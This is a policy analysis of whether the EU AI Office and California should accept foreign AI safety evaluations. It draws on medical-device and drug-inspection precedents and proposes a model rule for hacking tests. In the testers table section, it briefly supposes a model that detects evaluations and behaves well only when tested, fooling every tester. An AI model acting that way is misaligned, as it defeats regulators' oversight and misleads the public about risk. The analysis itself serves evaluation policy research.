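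A regulator also cannot assume that a gap in a test report hides a serious weakness. If nobody had a legitimate reason for secrecy, testers with sound reports would publish everything, and any gap would be a warning. But suppose that half of all reports have a serious weakness and that security rules force 60 percent of testers to withhold details, whatever the quality of their work. Suppose also that the rest withhold details only to hide a weakness. Of 100 reports, 80 will have gaps, and 50 of those 80 will have a serious weakness. A gap therefore raises the estimated chance of a weakness from 50 percent to about 63 percent, which is hardly enough to act on.

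A trusted person who has read the whole document can reduce this uncertainty without revealing secrets. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

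### Reasons and documents under EU law

The EU treaties oblige the Commission to give reasons for its decisions. If the AI Office restricted a model because of a secret British test, the developer could demand the evidence in court.

The Court of Justice faced a similar problem in 2013, in a case brought by Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. The EU had frozen his assets because a UN committee had listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda, and the Commission had only the committee's summary of its reasons. The Court held that the EU authorities had to substantiate at least one of those reasons. If they could not produce the evidence, the judges would rule on the material they had, and on that basis Kadi won. A developer would have a weaker claim than someone whose assets had been frozen, and courts usually give regulators more latitude on technical questions. Even so, the AI Office could lose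 a case because British authorities would not release a file.

This duty protects developers more than the public. If the AI Office relies on a reassuring foreign test and does nothing, there is normally no decision to challenge, and nobody is entitled to reasons. It is therefore legally easier for the Office to use a secret test to justify leniency than to justify restriction, the opposite of what a worried parliament would want.

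Members of the public can instead request documents under Regulation 1049/2001, which gives EU citizens and residents a right of access to documents that the institutions hold, including those they received from outsiders. This right would cover a British report in the AI Office's files, but not a test protocol that the institutions never received. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would harm public security or international relations. If the document comes from a foreign government and is classified at one of the higher levels, the Commission needs that government's consent to release it.

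In *Public.Resource.Org en Right to Know v Commissie* (CJEU, 2024), the Court of Justice strengthened the public's right of access to harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that a manufacturer can follow to show that a product complies with EU law. In 2018, two nonprofits asked the Commission for four such standards related to toy safety and chemicals (Verfassungsblog, 2024). The Commission refused on copyright grounds, and the EU's lower court agreed. The Court of Justice annulled the refusal, reasoning that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public therefore has an overriding interest in reading them. CEN and CENELEC, two of the official European standards bodies, stressed in *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) that the judgment left copyright in the standards intact.

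If EU law presumed that a model was safe because it had passed a British test, the test method would have much the same legal effect as a harmonised standard, and citizens could argue that they had a right to read it. Their argument would be weaker if the AI Office had only used the result as evidence. In either case, the judgment would not give citizens access to a classified test. It concerned commercial interests, which the public interest can outweigh, whereas the exceptions for public security and international relations have no such override.

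Publication also damages an AI test more than a toy safety test. A toymaker that knows how laboratories look for a harmful chemical still has to keep the chemical out of the toy, whereas a model can pass a published test because it was trained on the answers. If the EU gave a secret AI test more legal force, the case for publishing it would be stronger, but publication would make the test less useful.

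### Secrecy in domestic oversight

Supporters of recognition can answer that domestic oversight is partly secret too. Under California's SB 53, the state's public records law doesn't cover developers' reports on critical safety incidents or their summaries of risks from using models internally. SB 53 also lets developers redact the safety documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. In Europe, the Code of Practice asks developers to publish only summaries of their safety reports, and only where that helps assess or reduce systemic risk. A government that accepts these arrangements can't consistently reject a foreign test just because the public can't read all of it.

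The answer works against a demand for full publication. But Bovens's forum does not have to be the public, and other forums can still review what California keeps secret. SB 53 lets state officials pass incident reports to the legislature, and the California State Auditor can examine state agencies' records even when they are confidential. A developer that redacts a document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as security permits, and keep the original for five years. An investigator who suspects a cover-up can compare the two versions, which no California official could do with files held in London.

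In practice, California's oversight may be more limited than its legal powers suggest, because the state relies on a summary of internal risks that the company writes itself. State officials could well know more about how UK AISI built the Zero Energy network than about how a San Francisco developer assessed the dangers of its own unreleased models. Unlike readers of a foreign regulator's work, however, they have domestic institutions that can demand more information, if anyone chooses to use them.

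### Four ways to restore scrutiny

Confidential access for cleared officials would fix the first break in the Lyon example. The EU and the United Kingdom already have an agreement on protecting the classified information they exchange. An AI Office official could read the full protocol in a secure room, question the testers and check the logs. This would restore explanation and questioning only for the regulator, since Parliament would have to take the official's word for what was in the file.

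The official could make that word more useful by publishing a statement like METR's on whether the secret material had changed the AI Office's view. The tester should not have a veto over the statement. Anthropic had a veto over METR's October review. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed, but readers have to rely on their assurance. Access to the secret material is harder for US states to arrange, because foreign classified information would probably have to pass through the federal government.

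Closed parliamentary review adds an elected body that can pass judgement. A small group of cleared members would read the file and question their own regulator about it. Five US senators asked for something similar in August 2026, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. They requested an unclassified account of how the administration judges frontier models, with a classified annex if necessary. A parliamentary committee could press the AI Office to stop using British testers' results, but it could not discipline the testers, and voters would see little of the committee's reasoning.

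The main obstacle to domestic scrutiny is the need for foreign consent. In 2014 the European Ombudsman closed an inquiry because US authorities would not let her inspect a report on how Europol, the EU's police agency, was carrying out an agreement on bank-transfer data. Europol's own supervisory body had written the report, but the document contained American information. A parliament that wanted to read a British AI test could also be refused, unless Britain had agreed in advance to give it access.

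Delayed publication lets journalists, academics and the wider public examine the tests. Bovens describes accountability as retrospective, so a delay does not defeat it. UK AISI could release a test once it had built a replacement. By November, models had outgrown the network it used in April 2026, so it would have lost little by waiting about seven months. Testers who know that outsiders will eventually read their work also have a reason to be careful from the start. But a delay of two years, like the one before the institute's first trends analysis, would let a regulator rely on a flawed method for several generations of models. Instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous however long a government waits, so the most sensitive biological tests would have to remain unpublished.

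Joint test runs restore more of the chain of accountability than any of these. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI together tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, around the time of its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives their joint findings, and UK AISI reported that the model trailed the leading American ones. If AI Office staff took part in a run like this, they would be present when the testers decided how many attempts to allow and how to count refusals. They could then answer a parliamentary committee from their own knowledge, and they could face consequences in Brussels for a careless test.

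Joint testing uses some of the skilled staff that a regulator hoped to save by relying on others, although sending two people to London is far cheaper than building a laboratory. Access may be the harder problem. Neither government had a commercial reason to protect Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The two institutes also tested American models together before release in 2024, but a developer might now resist giving a third government access to an unreleased model, and the White House might support the developer.

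## The objection that developers will choose the most lenient tester

A developer that can refuse one tester and invite another has some say in who judges its model. This matters little as long as each government decides for itself whether to allow the model. But if a pass from any recognised tester were enough to sell a model in every market, developers would have a reason to look for the tester most likely to pass theirs. Governments might then soften their tests to attract developers, much as some cut taxes to attract companies.

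British MPs raised this objection about medical implants in 2012, and Europe's experience with implants is probably the best evidence of how the problem arises.

### How a developer could get an easier pass

A developer's simplest option is to pick a tester known for leniency. The tester doesn't have to be corrupt. A laboratory that allows a model one attempt at a break-in instead of ten, as in the earlier example, is much more likely to miss the danger. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in its guidance on outside evaluations, writing that capability claims are "only as strong as the elicitation behind them".

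A developer could also go from one tester to the next until one passes the model. This can work even if all the testers are equally strict, because every test has some chance of error.

A developer could also move to a country with a friendlier regulator. American corporations do something similar when they incorporate in Delaware for its company law. Physically moving would be difficult for frontier developers because they would have to take their researchers with them. They would also have little need to move if a test from any recognised country were enough. Moving would become attractive if governments recognised only tests from a developer's home country. That rule would also leave the home government judging a company whose jobs and taxes it wants to keep.

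### The odds with five testers

Suppose five governments test models independently, and each wrongly passes a dangerous model 10 percent of the time. If any one pass is enough, a developer that tries all five will get a dangerous model through unless every tester catches it. The chance that at least one tester wrongly passes it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If the model has to pass all five tests, the chance that it gets through falls to 0.1⁵, or 0.001 percent.

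Requiring five passes also blocks some safe models. If each tester wrongly fails a safe model 5 percent of the time, the model passes all five tests with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, so the rule blocks it about 23 percent of the time. In theory, requiring three passes out of five is much better than a single test at both stopping unsafe models and letting safe ones through.

| Passes required | Dangerous model gets through, if errors are independent | Dangerous model gets through, if testers share a blind spot | Safe model blocked, if errors are independent |
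|---|---|---|---|
| One, from a single tester | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Any one of five | 41% | 28% | Almost never |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 5% | 23% |

Real testers make some of the same mistakes, because they may use the same benchmarks or a model may fool them all in the same way. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models increasingly learn when someone is evaluating them. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test could pass five tests almost as easily as one. The "blind spot" column assumes that 5 percent of dangerous models fool every tester, and that each tester makes enough separate mistakes to bring its total error rate back to 10 percent.

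With this blind spot, the developer gains less by going from tester to tester, because its chance of getting a wrong pass falls from 41 to 28 percent. But requiring all five passes also protects the public far less, because the chance of a wrong pass under that rule rises to 5 percent, 5,000 times what it was without the blind spot. If the testers shared all their errors, the chance would be 10 percent under every rule, and extra testers would make no difference. Common test methods of the kind the international network is developing could therefore reduce both the benefit of shopping for a lenient tester and the value of a second opinion.

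The table also assumes that the testers are equally strict. If one wrongly passes 30 percent of dangerous models and the others pass 10 percent, a developer that knows which tester is the most lenient can triple a dangerous model's chance of passing by applying to that tester alone.

### Notified bodies and medical implants

In the EU, the manufacturer of a high-risk medical device such as a hip implant needs a certificate from a notified body. The manufacturer chooses and pays the body, and one certificate lets it sell the device throughout the EU. An opponent of recognition would fear a similar arrangement for AI.

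The system's best-known failure, the PIP breast implant scandal, is not clearly a case of a company choosing a lenient tester. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled many of its implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. Up to 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014). The fraud went undetected until 2010 because nobody tested the implants in a laboratory and notified bodies always announced their inspections in advance. PIP used a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, but the Commission does not suggest that PIP chose it for leniency. Any body that announced its visits could have missed the switch. For AI, the case better supports checking that the model on sale is the one the testers examined than it supports the objection about lenient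 testers.

An undercover investigation in 2012 produced more direct evidence. Reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph invented a hip implant, based on a real one that had been recalled worldwide, and approached 14 notified bodies in five countries. They wrote in its file that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body. The design still passed as acceptable for patients, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012). The reporters found notified bodies competing on price, speed and promised success rates. An employee of a Turkish body described the work as a "money making business" in which bodies lowered their standards to win customers. A Slovak body offered to "cross the line" and give advice on the application it would assess.

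The reporters approached 14 of more than 70 notified bodies, and some of the 14 said they would insist on a clinical study. The investigation shows that some testers were willing to compete by being lenient, but it doesn't show how many real manufacturers took advantage of that leniency. A week later, a House of Commons committee warned that manufacturers were seeking approval in the member states with the least strict regimes. Its chair, Andrew Miller, called the practice "forum shopping" in UK Parliament's *Tighten safety on medical implants* (2012).

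Government AI testers don't normally rely on fees from the companies they test, so they have less reason to please those companies. But they may rely on the companies for access to models, which could also give them a reason to be lenient.

### What the device reforms achieved

After the PIP scandal, experts from the Commission and several member states began inspecting notified bodies together. By May 2014 they had inspected bodies in 22 countries. Every inspection found between 5 and 20 failures to meet the requirements, and in about half of the countries at least one body had major failures. One body lost its designation entirely. Only five of 22 bodies inspected in the first year had ever made an unannounced visit to a manufacturer.

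The number of bodies that could certify general medical devices fell from 73 to 63 in a year, according to Clinica's *EU notified body numbers still yet to bottom out* (2015). The director of their trade association attributed the fall to tighter regulation and higher demands for competence.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, then directly addressed manufacturers' shopping for a lenient notified body. Article 53, reproduced in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, still lets manufacturers choose their notified body but bars them from applying to two at once for the same assessment. Manufacturers must declare any earlier refusal and any application they withdrew before a decision. A notified body must tell the others when a manufacturer withdraws an application.

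Nobody seems to have measured whether these rules reduced shopping for lenient notified bodies. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) reports no major safety crisis since the reform. It finds that the designation and oversight of notified bodies "remain uneven" and that the data from before 2017 are too patchy for a firm comparison.

In *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality*, Gandjour (2026) estimated that the reform might prevent 225 to 1,875 deaths a year in Germany, while the withdrawal of useful devices from the market might cause 163 to 1,884. The first range is based on the assumption that the new rules eliminate 75 percent of device-related deaths, so the study cannot show whether the rules work. Gandjour also cites research finding that devices approved first in the EU were 2.9 times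 as likely to face a later safety alert or recall as devices approved first in the United States, where a single federal agency decides. This is consistent with the theory that letting manufacturers choose their tester lowers standards, but the EU also required less clinical evidence at the time, which could explain the gap even if manufacturers did not seek out lenient testers.

### Strict markets can raise standards

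Competition between governments can strengthen their rules as well as weaken them. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. Carmakers that wanted to sell there had to build cleaner cars, and other states later adopted California's limits. Vogel called this the "California effect". In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford made a similar argument about the EU. A large market with strict rules and the capacity to enforce them can set standards for the world if companies can't easily avoid it and find it cheaper to make one product for everyone.

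Both effects depend on the strict market refusing to accept approval under weaker rules. If California had let carmakers sell any car that met another state's looser limits, they would have had no reason to build cleaner ones. A regulator that accepts every foreign pass therefore can't rely on the Brussels effect to protect it. But the effect does suggest that a regulator with a large market can demand good tests in return for recognition, because developers want to sell there.

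The EU may have less influence over AI developers than it had over companies that handle personal data. Schwab and colleagues report a disagreement about this. One view is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give full safety documentation only to European customers, so strict European rules need not help anyone else. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and customising the model for each market would cost too much. The second view seems right about training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the first seems more plausible for safeguards outside the model, such as vetting users, which a developer could vary by country fairly cheaply.

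*The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) argues that European requirements will spread if meeting them costs less than maintaining a separate compliance system for every country. Christoph wants a common format for test reports and an accreditation process that takes new evaluators no more than six months. Faster accreditation would help with the shortage of qualified testers. But notified bodies took an average of 1,041 days to gain designation under the new device rules, and oversight is still uneven, so a six-month process might let weak AI testers in.

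### Whether AI developers have shopped for testers

There appears to be no documented case of a frontier developer choosing a government tester because it was lenient. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a prior test by UK AISI, but the US request to withhold models may explain that. Nothing suggests the company took the model to an easier tester instead. Leading developers have generally kept sending their models to UK AISI, even though it publishes alarming results.

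This is only mildly reassuring, because a UK AISI result doesn't determine whether a developer can sell in any market. Developers have had little to gain from looking for a more lenient tester, and few governments could have offered them a serious alternative. Recognizing foreign evaluations could change both, since a government that wanted AI investment might set up an institute whose passing results EU and California regulators would accept.

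In the meantime, developers can get a favourable result more easily by giving a good tester too little to work with. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say that external evaluators often receive limited access, limited information and little time. They also point out that the EU Code asks for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. If a model breaks into a network in one attempt out of ten, a tester with time for 20 attempts will miss the danger about 12 percent of the time, but will miss it about 73 percent of the time if there is only time for three.

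Developers may also control what the public learns. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an arrangement in which evaluators could publish independently, but only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving auditors "deep, secure access to non-public information". If developers could not refuse, this would make it harder for them to withhold information from testers.

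Some American reformers want more competition between testers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that went to House committees on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), would license private organisations to verify developers' safety frameworks. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026), Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public should not have to depend on companies' voluntary disclosures, and they welcome the market for verification that the bill would create. Freedman runs Fathom, a group that praised the bill for holding companies and verifiers to one public standard.

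There is reason to be cautious about this plan, because notified bodies also had official designations and a common law to apply, and some still competed by lowering their standards. Insurance might counter this pressure. Freedman and Hadfield expect independent verification to make frontier AI risks insurable. An insurer that has to pay for an accident wants an accurate test, so it could charge a developer more for relying on a lenient verifier. This would work less well for a disaster too large for the insurer to pay for.

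### Assigning the tester

If a regulator assigns the tester, the developer can't choose a lenient one. In the example with one tester that wrongly passes 30 percent of dangerous models and four that wrongly pass 10 percent, random assignment would give a dangerous model a 14 percent chance of passing, compared with 30 percent if the developer chose the most lenient tester.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) supports the idea with an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their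 pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show how much assignment alone would achieve.

There are too few capable AI testers for random assignment to work well. If only one laboratory can run a demanding hacking test, that laboratory will get the work with or without random assignment, and a laboratory that is good at testing for hacking may know little about biology. But the EU can already choose the tester in some cases, because Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Developers can still choose who performs the evaluations required of them.

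### Registering tests and sharing failures

A public register of tests would expose developers that went from tester to tester until they got a pass. Suppose half of submitted models are dangerous and the testers have the error rates used earlier. A regulator that sees one pass should estimate about a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous. If the regulator learns that another tester had already failed the same model, that estimate should rise to about 65 percent.

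Developers would have to register each test before it began, so that they could not leave out the ones that went badly. Regulators want a developer that fails a test to fix the problem and try again, and the first result may no longer apply to the new version. The register would therefore also need to record which version of the model each tester examined.

The House of Commons committee wanted a public record of every approach by a manufacturer to a notified body, whereas Article 53 covers only applications. The undercover reporters asked 14 bodies for quotations. A real manufacturer could do the same today, apply only to the body that seemed most lenient, and have no refusal to declare. Even the committee's record would not show whether a developer had privately run the likely tests itself before bringing in an outside tester.

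Testers in different countries would also have to tell one another when a model fails. Swiss law, as reproduced by Lawbrary, already has a similar rule for medical devices. Applicants must declare earlier rejections and withdrawals in Switzerland or in any state with a relevant agreement with it. AI testers could report that a model had failed, and broadly why, without revealing the weakness to hackers.

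The reason for a failure matters. In the Commission's figures on 1,149 refused applications for device certificates, notified bodies refused 55 percent because they were not allowed to assess the product, and another 28 percent because the application was incomplete or the product was in the wrong legal category. A list of refusals without reasons would have made many manufacturers look suspicious when they had only applied to the wrong body or made a mistake in the application.

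### Giving more weight to foreign failures

A regulator could also accept foreign failures more readily than foreign passes. Developers have a reason to seek a pass but not a failure, so shopping among testers makes only passes less informative. If half of all submitted models are dangerous, a pass from a randomly assigned tester lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 50 to about 10 percent. If the developer could have tried all five testers and reports only that it got a pass, the chance falls only to about 29 percent. A failure from any one tester raises it to about 95 percent.

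But a regulator that automatically blocked every model with a foreign failure would in effect require all five passes, and would wrongly block 23 percent of safe models. And if only 5 percent of submitted models are dangerous, a model that fails one test is about as likely to be safe as dangerous. Governments may also have reasons to fail a foreign model that competes with a domestic one. It would be more sensible for the regulator to investigate a foreign failure and require the developer to explain the result or show that it has fixed the problem.

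All of these rules could backfire if testing remained voluntary. A developer that expected one failed test to count against it in every market might stop sending models to the strictest tester. UK AISI could then lose access because its tests were good, and regulators abroad would lose the reports they most needed. The AI Office faces less of this risk, because EU law requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and the Commission can order its own test.

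## Conditional recognition as a reply

Under conditional recognition, a regulator could specify what a foreign test must contain and accept only the reports that comply. Regulators in Brussels or Sacramento would reject a report from a laboratory that allowed a model only one attempt at a break-in or refused to show its logs. Most of these objections assume that a regulator has to accept whatever a recognised tester sends it, but scholars of trade have argued for decades that recognition rarely works without conditions.

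### Managed mutual recognition

The political scientist Kalypso Nicolaïdis calls this "managed mutual recognition". She developed the idea in the 1990s, largely from the EU's single market, where a company that may sell a product in one member state may generally sell it in the others. Nicolaïdis and Shaffer (2005), in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, argue that even there recognition always comes with conditions, and that governments can adjust it in four ways. They can require a foreign system to meet certain standards before recognition starts, and decide whether a foreign result counts at once or only after a further check. They can also limit recognition to certain products or activities, and add later safeguards such as monitoring, information sharing and a way to end recognition.

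A government can loosen one condition of recognition if it tightens another. For example, if the AI Office had too few staff to assess UK AISI thoroughly in advance, it could begin by accepting results from only one kind of hacking test, check every report before relying on it, and widen the arrangement as it learned how UK AISI works.

Nicolaïdis explains in *Mutual Recognition of Regulatory Regimes* (1997) that the safeguards matter because a recognition agreement is an "insecure" contract, in which each government promises to supervise its own companies properly but neither can fully observe whether the other does. Her remedies, in the chapter *Implementing MRAs*, include a permanent right of access for the other side's inspectors, a duty to report changes, and explicit terms for withdrawing. Elicitation in AI tests is at least as hard to observe from abroad as this supervision.

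Conditions also have political value. An early draft of the EU's services directive would have let firms work across the Union largely under their home country's rules, and it met fierce opposition. Nicolaïdis and Schmidt (2007) attribute this opposition partly to the drafters overlooking the EU's own experience of managing recognition.

### California's clause on federal rules

Section 22757.13 of California's SB 53 already contains a small piece of conditional recognition, for reports of critical safety incidents such as a death or injury caused by loss of control over a model. A developer normally has 15 days to report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

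Suppose a federal agency adopts a rule that gives developers ten days to report the same incidents to the federal government. Under subdivision (h), the Office may designate that rule by regulation if its reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The ten-day deadline is stricter than California's 15-day one. But if the federal rule lacked California's 24-hour deadline for emergencies, officials would have to decide whether it was still "substantially equivalent", which the law does not define.

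Designation lets a developer comply through the federal rule, but only if it declares to the Office under subdivision (i) that it intends to do so. The developer then satisfies the California section to the extent that it follows the federal rule, and a breach of the federal rule becomes a breach of state law. Such a developer would therefore violate California law if it reported on day 12, even though it would have met California's own deadline.

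If Washington later extended its deadline to 60 days, subdivision (j) would require the Office to revoke the designation. The California Legislature thus lets officials choose whether to grant recognition but requires them to end it once equivalence is lost. That is sensible for a safety law, because officials who are unsure can decline to grant recognition.

The clause could weaken domestic scrutiny because a federal rule can qualify even if it does not require developers to send their reports to California. Starting in 2027, the Office must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and that summary could contain little if the largest developers all reported to Washington instead. California could still punish late reports, but it would lose the easiest way to notice them.

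California does not appear to have designated any federal rule by early December 2026. No federal statute appears to require developers to report these incidents, so the state has had few rules to choose from. Federal guidance can also qualify, so a developer could make voluntary guidance binding on itself under state law. Illinois has a similar clause, which also covers risk assessments and audits. It is less clear whether New York offers the same option.

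SB 53's clause shows that a US state can accept another government's rule, enforce it as its own and stop accepting it when it weakens, although the clause does not allow California to recognise AI evaluations or anything from a foreign government. Extending the method to evaluations would be harder, because officials can compare two deadlines quickly but would need experts to compare two hacking tests.

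### Where the 1998 agreement broke down

The EU and the United States tried recognition on a much larger scale in an agreement that took effect in December 1998. It covered six sectors: telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another), electrical safety, recreational boats, medical devices and inspections of drug factories. For the most part, each side kept its own rules. A European laboratory would check a product against American requirements before export, and an American laboratory would check products bound for Europe against European requirements.

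The results varied with the agency in charge. The Federal Communications Commission, which had certified new telecommunications equipment itself, began to let private laboratories do so. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which oversaw electrical safety, was reluctant to accept laboratories chosen by European governments. Nicolaïdis and Shaffer report that no American interest group pressed OSHA to accept them. US manufacturers did not need an outside laboratory's certificate to sell such equipment in Europe, and the laboratories that OSHA had already approved would only have faced more competition. By May 2002 the EU was preparing to withdraw from that part of the agreement.

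Coverage of medical devices was at first limited to bandages and other lower-risk products, with a pilot programme that might lead to wider coverage. The part of the agreement on drug factories "was never fully implemented", according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026).

This history could partly reassure a critic of recognition. Although trade officials wanted the agreement more than the safety agencies did, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and OSHA still obstructed it where they thought their missions were at risk. But OSHA's resistance also suited the laboratories and manufacturers it already dealt with, so an agency's refusal does not prove that the foreign test was poor.

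In 2004 the European Commission concluded that recognition agreements in which each side's laboratories apply the other side's separate standards had proved unattainable. It preferred agreements based on common or equivalent standards. On that view, the testing guidance that the international network of AI institutes began to publish in 2026 has to come before any recognition agreement.

### Drug-factory inspections since 2017

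The two sides rescued the part on drug factories by reversing the order of events. Under a new annex, which took effect on 1 November 2017, neither side relied on an inspectorate before assessing it and finding it capable. The EU approved the FDA in June 2017. The FDA had to judge a separate authority in each of the EU's 28 member states, which took five years, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*. It approved the last one, Slovakia's, on 11 July 2019.

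The FDA's recognition of EU inspectors varies by country and product. According to FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, the agency relies on Slovakia's inspectors for human medicines only when they visit a factory that makes a single, chemically synthesised ingredient for drugs taken by mouth. Its recognition of Malta excludes sterile drugs and biological products. For every country, the arrangement covers only routine surveillance inspections and excludes human blood, tissues, organs and advanced therapies such as gene therapy. Human vaccines are still excluded nine years after the arrangement began. It was extended to veterinary medicines in May 2023 for 16 member states, and the FDA finished assessing the remaining states in May 2026.

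The inspectorates exchange findings and leave the decision about each medicine to the regulator responsible for it. Abdoo (2019), in *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex*, described the FDA's plan as reliance on each other's "factual findings". In the terms used for AI models, the regulators recognise each other's test results but reach their own verdicts. Both sides also kept the right to inspect for themselves in exceptional cases.

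The measured savings are modest. The FDA's annual report for 2019, quoted in the trade article *MRA*, says the agency cut its routine surveillance inspections in the EU by 25 percent that year because it could use its partners' reports. The arrangement did not cover all 28 countries until July, so a full year of coverage might have saved more. Later figures don't show whether it did. *Despite MRA* reports that the FDA's drug inspections rose from 548 in 2022 to 776 in 2023, but those are worldwide totals, and the agency was catching up after the pandemic.

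The pandemic also revealed an overlooked benefit of assessing foreign regulators in advance. When FDA inspectors could not travel, the agency tried several substitutes for visits. FDA officials said that only European regulators' reports could replace the agency's own inspections in meeting its legal duty to inspect routinely, according to *Inspections*, from RAPS, a professional association for regulatory staff. The FDA could use those reports because it had already assessed the regulators who wrote them, which is slow work. A regulator that waits until it urgently needs a foreign AI test will not have time for that assessment.

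| | 1998 agreement | 2017 annex |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Six sectors | Inspections of drug factories |
| When reliance was meant to start | After a general agreement, with trust to be built along the way | Only after an assessment of each authority |
| Authorities assessed | Varied by sector | The FDA, and 28 national authorities for human medicines |
| Outcome | Progress in telecommunications; electrical safety and drug inspections stalled | In operation for every member state since July 2019 |

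The comparison supports assessing testers first, though it is only one pair of cases. By 2017 the two sides also had almost 20 more years of contact between inspectors and had run several pilot projects, which would have made any agreement easier.

### A model rule for one hacking test

A recognition rule for AI would have to be narrower than either of these arrangements, because a test of hacking and a test of biological knowledge have little in common. The AI Office could adopt the rule below only to decide whether a foreign report counts as evidence about a model's ability to take over a company network without human help.

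| Term | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Scope | The test measures attacks on a simulated company network without human help. It counts as evidence on that question only, and any foreign verdict has no effect. |
| Model version | The tester examines the version that the developer sells. If the developer trains the model further, a failed attack by the earlier version no longer counts. |
| Minimum elicitation | The model gets at least 30 attempts of up to 72 hours each, with safeguards off. The tester counts refusals separately. |
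| Independence | The developer has no say over the tester's staff, methods or conclusions, and no payment depends on the result. |
| Access to methods | The AI Office receives complete logs. Its cleared staff may inspect the network and question the testers, and it may publish whether secret material affected its view. |
| Notice of changes | The tester gives 30 days' notice before it changes the network, the scoring or the time limit, and reports any flaw it discovers at once. |

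The figures of 30 attempts and 72 hours are debatable but not arbitrary. A model that can take over the network in one attempt out of ten will fail 30 attempts in a row about 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰). The 72-hour limit allows for slow successes like those of GPT-6 Astra on UK AISI's Zero Energy network.

By setting these figures, the AI Office would make some of the value judgements that a foreign tester would otherwise make. If it thought a 4 percent chance of missing the danger was too high, it could ask for 44 attempts, which would lower the chance to about 1 percent. The rule therefore partly answers the objection that a measurement reflects the tester's priorities.

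The minimum elicitation requirement should apply only when a developer wants to use a model's failure as evidence that it lacks a capability. If the model breaks into a system after three short attempts, those attempts are enough to show that it can.

### An invented report under the rule

Suppose a government institute outside the EU tests a model, K, in March on two simulated networks, one weakly defended and one hardened. K takes over the weak network in 12 of 40 attempts and the hardened network in none of 40. In April the developer trains K further to improve its coding, and in May it puts the new version on sale in Europe. The developer sends the AI Office the institute's report as evidence that K cannot break into a well-defended company.

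The report meets four of the six terms. The test falls within the scope. The institute is independent, since its own government funds it and the developer supplied only access to the model. The AI Office has the complete logs and an invitation to inspect the networks. The institute changed its scoring in February and gave six weeks' notice.

The evaluation fails the term on model version because the developer trained K again after the test, and better coding could well make K better at hacking. It also fails the term on elicitation because, although forty attempts are more than enough, the institute stopped each one after 24 hours.

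The AI Office can still use much of the report. The 12 successes are evidence that K could take over a weakly defended network in March, and the Office can reasonably presume that the version now on sale still can unless the developer shows otherwise. The 40 failures show only that the March version rarely or never beat the hardened network within a day, so the developer's claim about well-defended companies is not yet established.

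The Office also knows that it still needs at least 30 attempts on the hardened network by the version on sale, with a 72-hour limit. If the institute still has the network, it can run them for $5,000 or more, based on the cost of UK AISI's runs with GPT-6.2 Astra. Without such a rule, a regulator might have accepted the whole report or ignored it, and either would have been worse.

However, a tester could run 30 attempts of 72 hours with clumsy prompts and poor tools, meet every term of the rule and still miss what the model can do, because no rule can fully define trying hard. The regulator could narrow this gap by asking the tester to start with a model whose abilities are already known. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, is known to beat the Zero Energy network. If a laboratory ran Astra on that network and could not get the same result, its failures with a new model would be very weak evidence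 of that model's limits.

### Who decides that a test is good enough

This reply depends largely on who judges whether a foreign test meets the terms. SB 53 leaves that decision with California, and under the 2017 annex each side assesses the other. In both cases the government that will rely on the work decides whether it is good enough, so recognition does not transfer the final say. Recognition would transfer it if the terms let the testing government certify itself, or sent disputes to a joint committee that could overrule the relying government.

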